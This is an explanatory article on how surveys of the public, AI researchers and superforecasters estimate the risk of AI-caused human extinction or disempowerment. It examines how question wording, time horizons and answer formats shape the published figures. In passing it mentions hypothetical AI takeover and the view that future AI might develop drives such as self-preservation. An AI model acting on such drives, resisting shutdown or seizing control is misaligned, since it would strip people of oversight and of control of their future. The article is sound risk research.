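# What the public, AI researchers and superforecasters say when asked the same question about AI extinction

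## What has to match before two groups have answered the same question?

Researchers, pollsters and forecasting organisations have asked people for about a decade whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and the answers look very far apart. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Commentators usually quote 5 percent for AI researchers and below 1 percent for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record.

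The 63 percent is a share of people, while the other two figures are probabilities, so they don't show that the public is more than ten times as worried as the researchers. The researchers' question also covered outcomes in which humans survive, and the superforecasters' question covered only the period up to 2100. Few of the numbers in circulation come from matched questions, which give two or more groups the same event, cause, time horizon, conditions and answer format.

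### The three groups

"The public" usually means a sample that a polling firm recruits to resemble the adult population or the electorate. Some studies use a narrower group instead, such as college graduates or a lecture audience.

Two rather different groups are called AI experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15 percent of those contacted. This survey is the 2023 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) and the source of the 5 percent. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited "domain experts", chosen for their knowledge of the risk in question rather than a forecasting record. Only 29 AI experts answered the tournament's question on AI extinction.

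A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical and economic. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Nobody has a track record on extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, cautions that evidence is limited that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to forecasts decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

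### Medians, means and shares

Suppose ten people give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, in percent: 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 40 and 80. The median is the middle answer when they are listed in order. Here it is 3 percent, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 14.3 percent, mostly because of the two highest answers. If the highest answer were 100 percent instead of 80, the mean would rise to 16.3 percent and the median would not change.

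Now a pollster asks the same ten people whether AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent or more might well say yes, since a one-in-fifty chance that everybody dies is serious. Six of the ten say yes, so the headline share is 60 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind and the median probability is still 3 percent.

A majority can also call AI extinction "likely" when the median estimate is low, though this happens less easily than with "a risk". If six people in ten said "likely" and meant "more probable than not", the median would have to be above 50 percent. But if the only options are "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" and "very likely", a person who puts the probability at 2 percent and doesn't want to rule extinction out has to choose "somewhat likely", and six in ten can again end up on the "likely" side. So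 a majority for "likely" or "a risk" shows only that the median is above the probability at which respondents begin to use the word, and pollsters rarely ask what that probability is.

Real surveys have the same lopsided shape. In the ESPAI, the question with the 5 percent median had a mean of 16.2 percent. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a more extreme case, several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He asked for the chance of human extinction within 50 years. The medians ran from 0.00001 percent to 1 percent and the means from 11 to 18 percent. Between 11 and 18 percent of respondents put the chance at 50 percent or higher, and a minority of that size can produce such means almost by itself. If 15 percent of a sample answer 80 percent on average and everyone else answers roughly zero, the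 mean is 12 percent. An author could truthfully cite the medians to show that the public thinks extinction practically impossible, or the means to show that it gives extinction about one chance in seven.

Poll shares can vary just as much with the wording of the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, 27 percent of registered voters said extinction because of AI was likely, in a poll reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can be very concerned about extinction even if they think the chance of it is 1 percent.

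### What has to match

Both groups must have been asked about the same event. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans; the XPT set the line at a world population below 5,000. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. The ESPAI question covers both ("human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"), so nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent is for extinction alone. An AI takeover that left a few million people alive and powerless would count in the ESPAI but not as extinction in the XPT. This difference matters because some tournament participants argued for low numbers on the grounds that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. An AI catastrophe requires far fewer deaths than extinction. It means that AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity (some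 800 million people today) within five years. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 2.13 percent for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38 percent for extinction by the same date.

The questions must also ask about the same cause. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has used its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to put the same AI questions to experts, superforecasters and the US public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the May and June 2026 wave, assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10 percent for one that AI causes. Wording about the cause can also produce logically inconsistent results. The ESPAI asked some researchers a narrower version of the extinction question, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10 percent, twice the median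 for AI advances in general, although the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. No researcher saw both versions, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within one person's answers.

Both forecasts have to cover the same period, or horizon. If AI progress is slow, the median LEAP expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Polls often set no horizon. In Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, for example, 53 percent of respondents called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

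Conditions affect answers at least as much as time horizons do. The same LEAP experts gave 2 percent by 2100 under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. Each number is conditional on its scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted both numbers and gave rapid progress a one in five chance, with slow progress as the only alternative, would hold an overall probability of 3.6 percent. Quoting the 10 percent without its condition would make that person's estimate look nearly three times as high as it is.

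The answer format also has to match. It may be a free number, odds such as "1 in 1,000", a range to tick, or words. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave a lecture audience at Harvard seven ranges to choose from and counted every answer in the lowest, "under 5%", as 2.5 percent. A respondent who shared the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent would have been recorded at more than six times that figure. Odds can affect answers far more than ranges do. Grace and colleagues mention that in research connected with the XPT, college graduates' answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was put to them.

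Background text is whatever respondents read or hear before they answer. Kestin and Soares's study is a rather extreme test of its effect, because the audience took the same survey before and after about an hour of talk, conversation and questions. The speaker was Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that advanced AI threatens extinction. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. An introductory paragraph in a questionnaire is much less exposure, but it may still move the groups by different amounts, because most of the public, unlike most AI researchers, has heard only a little about the subject.

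Polls and tournaments give people different incentives. The XPT's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. The closer those predictions were to the others' actual forecasts, the better the participants scored. They could also win prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar lists both incentives among the features that set the tournament apart from expert surveys. These rewards probably encourage people to think for longer, but they might also encourage people to stay close to the crowd, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart from the answers alone.

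The last thing that has to match is the date when each group was asked. XPT forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A gap in dates is hard to correct for because opinion does not move in one direction. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Among AI researchers, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, but the median did not change.

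### Converting one horizon into another

Time horizon is the only item on the list that looks as if arithmetic could fix it. Suppose the risk is the same every year, at a rate r. Then the probability that the event happens within T years is 1 − e^(−rT). If a researcher gives 5 percent over 100 years, the yearly rate is r = −ln 0.95 / 100, or about 0.05 percent. The tournament's horizon, from 2022 to 2100, is 78 years, which at that rate gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.04), or about 3.9 percent, roughly one percentage point lower.

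The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for AI. It suits risks like asteroid impact, which is about as likely one year as the next. The danger from AI comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet, so the risk should be very low until they exist, might be highest around the time they arrive, and could fall afterwards if humanity stays in control through that period.

The tournament's own forecasts do not fit a constant rate either. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38 percent evenly over 78 years would give about 0.04 percent by 2030. Their actual median for 2030 was 0.0001 percent, some 400 times lower. The medians for the three dates imply these yearly risks of extinction from AI:

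| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.00001% | 0.003% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.0015% | 0.05% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.007% | 0.04% |

These are differences between group medians, so they may not describe any one person's view. But the superforecasters' yearly risk keeps climbing into the second half of the century, while the experts' levels off or drops slightly after 2050. A conversion that suits one group will therefore be wrong for the other.

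The ESPAI's best-known question has no time horizon. Any constant yearly risk above zero would make extinction certain over unlimited time, so a researcher who answers 5 percent cannot have a constant rate in mind. When Grace and colleagues added "within the next 100 years" for a separate group of 655 researchers, the median was again 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent, compared with 16.2 percent without the time limit. Researchers may expect nearly all of the risk to fall within this century or so, or they may pay little attention to the horizon. Either way, the 3.9 percent is best treated as a rough indication of how little a 22-year difference matters.

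### Three grades of study

Studies that set the public, researchers and superforecasters side by side differ a good deal in how much of the list they satisfy.

The best comparisons come from same-instrument studies, in which one organisation puts one question to several groups at about the same time. The XPT with its public survey is one, and LEAP is another. Even then, the conditions rarely match completely. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts spent months arguing in teams and writing out their reasons, while the public filled in a questionnaire. A report can also treat the answers as answers to a different question. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error involving a question with a "metaprediction" framing, which asks people to predict other people's judgments, and the institute revised its report.

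In a borrowed-wording study, someone asks one group a question that another group has already answered. Kestin and Soares did this in March 2026 with the ESPAI question, which they asked an audience before and after a talk. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median before the talk was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. Their paper gives four reasons the comparison is loose: the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, the question included an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", the answers came in ranges, and more than two years had passed. Several of these differences would tend to raise the estimate, and the study can't separate their effects. Borrowed wording gives a much more useful comparison when the new sample is representative and nothing else about the question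 or answer format changes.

Most contrasts in news coverage compare unrelated surveys, such as the Politico poll and the ESPAI. Both are about advanced AI and neither sets a time horizon, but they differ in the event, answer format and date. Politico reports a share of respondents while the ESPAI reports a median estimate, so subtracting the ESPAI's 5 from Politico's 63 is meaningless. Such polls can still show whether concern is rising when the same question is repeated, as YouGov's two readings do, but they cannot show how far the public's views are from the researchers'.

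## Where does the 5 percent figure for AI researchers come from?

The 5 percent figure dates to 2016, when Katja Grace and several colleagues first asked researchers who had published machine-learning papers how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent, and it was the same in 2022 and 2023. The figure now in circulation comes from answers given in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI has advanced for more than three years since then, so the figure is best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time. The publication dates can make it seem more recent, because Grace and colleagues released a preprint in January 2024 and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in October 2025.

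### Who answered

The team tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 of the other 18,459 people answered at least one question. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, from NeurIPS and ICML only.

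The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the team offered one group $50 and another nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The final response rate of 15 percent is low but not unusual. In the *FAQ* for AI Impacts, the Berkeley research organisation that runs the survey, Grace cites an analysis that would predict about 10 percent for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

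No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. The team gave most questions to a random subset of respondents so that the survey could cover more topics in about 15 minutes.

### The four wordings

Every respondent estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

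Near the end, each respondent also got one of three versions of a direct question. About half got the general version, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About a quarter got the control version, which replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The rest got the 100-year version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

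| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control: "human inability to control" AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year: "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means vary much more than the medians. The mean of 9 percent is especially odd, because the same people's answers to the direct questions averaged 14 to 19 percent. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and permanent disempowerment, and assuming that human-level AI will exist should, if anything, raise the answer. Perhaps fewer people give very high answers when they have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, because two of those outcomes are good and they have just considered the possibility of rapid growth in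 human flourishing.

Researchers also disagree with each other far more than a single figure can show. Grace and colleagues reported in the preprint that the middle half of answers to the general version spanned 19 percentage points. On the long-run question, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome.

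A survey of a similar sample found a lower figure. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same range of outcomes. The researchers' median probability for "extremely bad" was 2 percent.

### Why the narrower question drew the higher answer

In 2022, as in 2023, the median was 10 percent for the control version and 5 percent for the general one. One person could not coherently give both answers, but two random groups can produce these medians, either because one group happens to contain more worried people or because the wording changes what people answer. In 2022 chance was a reasonable explanation. The groups had only 149 and 162 members, and the means were 15.7 percent for the general version and 20.5 percent for the control version. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary between random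 samples, is about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of 4.8 points is not very surprising. In 2023 the gap shrank to 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger and the standard error was only about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the wording very probably affects the answers.

A likely reason is that the phrase "human inability to control" AI describes how the disaster would happen. People tend to find an outcome more probable when the question includes a cause, and the general version leaves them to think of one themselves.

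The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it is. People asked for a probability mostly write round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5 to 10. On the general version, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, and on the control version 51 percent did. That difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median, so the 5 percent figure was itself fairly close to being 10 percent.

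Wording had a much larger effect on the same researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when the question was about all *occupations*, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years between answers to two questions that sound nearly the same. The effect of wording on both the extinction medians and these dates is a reason not to treat any of the numbers as precise.

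### What the 5 percent includes

News coverage in January 2024 generally reported the result as a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, although the direct questions also cover disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that the split between the two is unknown and mentions some evidence that literal extinction is the smaller part. Several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers commonly worry more about things other than extinction.

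Three quarters of the respondents also answered a direct question with no time limit. None of the versions specified how fast AI would progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median forecast of 3 percent, for extinction alone and only up to 2100.

### Was the questionnaire slanted?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He points out that for some questions, respondents must assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. He argues that almost any result from such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

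The assumption can't explain the 5 percent, because only the long-run question contains it and the general version has the same median. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer from the survey's data. All four wordings mention extinction, so no group of respondents thought about AI's long-run effects without that prompt. Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk real, and that at least one survey should ask them.

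Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions invite baseless speculation because they don't specify by what mechanism humans would die out. His criticism is fair for the general version. But the control version hints at a mechanism and got higher answers, so a more specific questionnaire would not necessarily have produced lower numbers.

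Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey did not require them to justify their answers. Grace hardly disputes this and calls the forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. On that view, the 5 percent figure is good evidence of researchers' opinions but much weaker evidence of the risk from AI.

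Some critics also distrust the funding, because AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that such surveys have been easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

### Who did not answer

About 15,700 people received the invitation and did not respond. If worried researchers were much more willing than others to take part, the median would be too high.

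Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Neither difference seems to affect the 5 percent figure much, because the median on the extinction questions was 5 percent in both industry and academia, and women made up only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond and had a higher median, 10 percent, so their lower response rate would, if anything, make the overall figure too low.

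Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she did herself. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to take part, at 69 percent of the average rate. But 59 percent of those who took part put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48 percent, among people with 20 or more years in their field. Mitchell also objects that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. The response data cannot show how researchers who publish there would have answered.

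The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little about the danger, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10 percent chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

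But this defence also makes the 5 percent figure less reliable. The example given for "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", so some of the answers behind the figure were made up on the spot. Among those who had thought about the question a lot, the median was 9 percent. Thinking more might lead people to higher estimates, or people who are already worried might think about the subject more. The survey results can't show which explanation is right.

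The same defence does not address people who didn't respond because they think the whole topic is nonsense. On the long-run question, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5 percent if such sceptics made up about 16 percent of the non-respondents, or some 2,500 people. This assumes that the sceptics put the risk at practically zero and that all the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, 58 percent of whom gave 5 percent or more.

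There is very little evidence on the real number. In the 2024 round, the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people replied. Two had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. That is about 17 percent, but the sample is tiny, and people who object to a survey don't necessarily put the risk at zero. Grace thinks even 10 percent is unlikely. All this is compatible with a true median of 3 or 4 percent, but a median close to zero would probably require far more sceptics than anyone has found signs of.

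### Few answers per question, and whether 5 percent means 5 percent

Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the 100-year version because each respondent received just one of three versions. About 95 percent of all respondents answered one of the three. AI Impacts adds that the versions can support each other, since if the median is 5 percent for the next 100 years, it should be at least 5 percent for all time.

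A more serious doubt is whether people who aren't used to very small probabilities write "5" when they mean something like 0.01 percent. The college graduates in the tournament research gave far lower answers after seeing examples of unlikely events expressed as odds, and Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to AI researchers. Grace gives two reasons for thinking the effect is small here. Someone who meant 0.01 percent but felt they had to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. And many respondents gave 10 percent or 50 percent, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number. These arguments are sensible, but none of the published rounds tested for the effect by giving a random half of the researchers the examples and the odds format.

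### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

The closest thing to a survey without Dietterich's "doomer" prompt is one by the Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London (UCL), which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included the open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 replies by hand and placed only 3.4 percent under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Another 4 percent were about alignment and control, and 1 percent were about disempowerment.

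Karanam concludes that researchers are on the whole not concerned about an existential threat. This goes a little further than the question supports, because it asked for their greatest worry. Someone who thinks misinformation is nearly certain and extinction has a 5 percent chance could easily write "misinformation". The 3.4 percent is also a share of people, not an estimate of how likely extinction is.

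The two surveys found similar priorities. The ESPAI respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. The UCL result also shows that researchers rarely think of extinction first, which makes it more plausible that many ESPAI respondents had no settled estimate before taking the survey.

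The UCL survey also has a problem with non-response. According to AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey, only 4 percent of the people contacted took part, and the published account does not describe efforts to measure the resulting bias.

### Has the figure moved since 2023?

Several newer surveys have reached AI researchers or people close to them, but they mostly measured something other than the probability of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers, after emailing 1,090. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI.) Respondents rated their agreement with a list of statements. Some 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120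 percent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently do so if they put the risk at a few percent and often read about people who put it at 50 percent.

Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others saw it as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. Those who saw AI as a tool were less worried and knew less of the safety literature. Similarly, ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. Neither result shows whether learning about the subject makes people more worried or worried people choose to learn more about it.

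*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35 percent said that somewhat or much slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, although the questions differ and the samples probably do too. A policy preference can't be converted into a probability, because a person might want to slow down at a 2 percent risk of extinction, or carry on at 10 percent because they expect large benefits.

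In February 2026, 59 participants in a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median researcher's in 2023. One participant put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The question also covered causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but the larger difference is in who answered. People seldom make a career of preventing a catastrophe that they consider very unlikely. The results show what leaders in AI safety think, but they are little evidence of whether the typical NeurIPS author has become more worried.

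A direct comparison would require a new ESPAI round, and the team ran one in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* in July 2025, Grace replied that the results should be out soon. The 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published results.

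## What does the public say when the wording comes close to the researchers'?

The most quoted polls on AI and extinction let people answer in words. A few surveys ask for a percentage, and two studies borrowed their questions from surveys of AI researchers. The public's answers are much closer to the researchers' in some of these than in others.

### Answers in words

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty percent called that very likely, 34 percent somewhat likely, 32 percent not very likely and 14 percent not likely at all. The first two answers make up the 53 percent reported in headlines, which differs from their sum of 54 because of rounding.

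The split is close to even, so the median estimate is probably near the point where people switch from "not very likely" to "somewhat likely". The question doesn't specify a probability for that point, which could be 10 percent or 50 percent.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that many people call something "somewhat likely" when they think its chance is well below 50 percent. 61 percent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24 percent must have called both likely, and it is hard to see how anyone could think both more probable than not. Similarly, 53 percent called the destruction of humanity by AI likely, but only 47 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6 percent must have given the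 first answer but not the second. That makes sense if by "somewhat likely" they meant a chance of 10 or 20 percent, though some may also have ticked boxes without much thought.

YouGov offered no "not sure" option on this question. On the question just before it, about AI's effect on humanity, 13 percent chose "not sure". If 13 percent of the people behind each of the four answers had chosen "not sure" here too, the 53 percent would have been about 46 percent, less than a majority.

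In Politico's poll, the firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September 2026 about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17 percent called this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15 percent presumably didn't know.

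The median respondent therefore saw a "moderate" risk, which has no agreed numerical meaning. A moderate risk of rain might be 40 percent, while a moderate risk of dying in an operation might be 2 percent. "Almost certain" is more informative. If the people who chose it meant at least 90 percent, the sample's mean estimate would be at least about 15 percent even if everyone else meant zero. The researchers' mean in the ESPAI was 16.2 percent. So Politico's result is compatible with a public that is, on average, about as pessimistic as the researchers were in 2023, or far more pessimistic.

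The poll asked about risk, but headlines about it described fear. Common Dreams titled its article *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore's title referred to terror. A person can see a moderate risk of something without being afraid of it.

The poll for The Argument came between these two. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and only 27 percent called extinction from AI likely. Most of the variation among the three polls is much more likely to come from the questions than from changes in opinion, since public alarm would have had to fall by half in seven months and then more than double in three and a half. "Go extinct" is more definite than "destroy humanity", and seeing a moderate risk is a weaker claim than calling something likely.

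People's behavior points in the same direction. Only 6 percent of voters polled by The Argument put AI among their top two issues. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) presents it as a puzzle that a majority believes AI may destroy humanity, yet the largest AI safety protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. Part of the explanation may be that many people who tick "somewhat likely" or "moderate" don't hold the belief that headlines attribute to them.

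### The effect of a time limit

In early 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time frame. Of respondents, 17 percent said very likely and 27 percent somewhat likely. In April of that year the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults a similar question with time limits. It found that 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years.

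The fall from YouGov's 44 percent to 22 percent has at least two causes. Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years, and it also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which gave an option to people who had a small probability in mind. The difference between 9 and 22 percent is easier to interpret because only the period changed. The public clearly responded to the time limit, unlike the AI researchers, whose median was 5 percent with and without a 100-year limit. But a limit of 10 years is much more restrictive than a limit of 100.

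People might hide their real view on AI extinction for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent, not far above the 9 percent who said so themselves, so people were probably not hiding much, if anything.

### A number instead of a word

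Two months later Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults to estimate, as a percentage, the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*). The median was 15 percent and the mean 26 percent. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people answered zero.

Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take surveys (about 76 cents for this one). The invitation described it only as a survey about current attitudes, so people can't have joined because of an interest in AI. Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to adjust the answers to the make-up of the US population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. This doesn't fully replace a random sample, because people who sign up for survey websites may differ from others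 in ways the model leaves out.

This survey matches the ESPAI better than any of the polls in words. The two took place four months apart, and both asked for a percentage. The closest of the ESPAI's questions is the version with a 100-year limit:

| | US public, June 2023 | AI researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI |
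| Horizon | By 2100 (77 years) | Within 100 years |
| Answer format | Percentage | Percentage |
| Median | 15% | 5% |
| Mean | 26% | 14.4% |

The public's median estimate is three times the researchers', and its mean is not quite twice theirs. The two remaining differences between the questions can't explain these gaps, because the public was asked about a narrower event over a shorter period, which should have lowered its estimates.

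The two distributions also overlap a lot. Half of the public gave about 15 percent or more, while 41 percent of the researchers gave 10 percent or more, so a randomly chosen researcher would quite often be more pessimistic than a randomly chosen member of the public. Elsey and Moss compared their result with the published estimates of well-known people in the field, which ranged from 2 or 3 percent to above 90 percent, and concluded that the public's views were not obviously at odds with theirs.

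The 15 percent figure may not be what the typical American believed. The survey's main purpose was to measure support for a statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, had published a few days earlier. The statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents read it in the same questionnaire. The order of topics in the write-up suggests they read it before giving their estimates, which may have pushed the estimates up.

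The number is also hard to reconcile with Rethink Priorities' own April results. In April, 66 percent of the public called extinction from AI "not at all likely", while in June only 13 percent answered zero. A difference in time horizon may explain some of this, but many people must use "not at all likely" for probabilities above zero. Also in April, only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war. Someone who gives AI a 15 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and thinks nuclear war is more likely to do so, must put the combined chance above 30 percent. The April question about causes set no date, so people could avoid this implication if they expected the nuclear war after 2100. But it seems more likely that few of them had compared the risks at all. Elsey and Moss suggest asking for probabilities of several threats side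 by side, and they warn that answers may depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Which causes people name themselves

Surveys in other countries have mostly asked what might cause extinction, not how probable it is. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They listed climate change most often (58 percent), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent). Nine percent listed AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, had earlier asked a similar question about the period to 2100, and about 7 percent of respondents in the United States and 11 percent in the Netherlands named AI.

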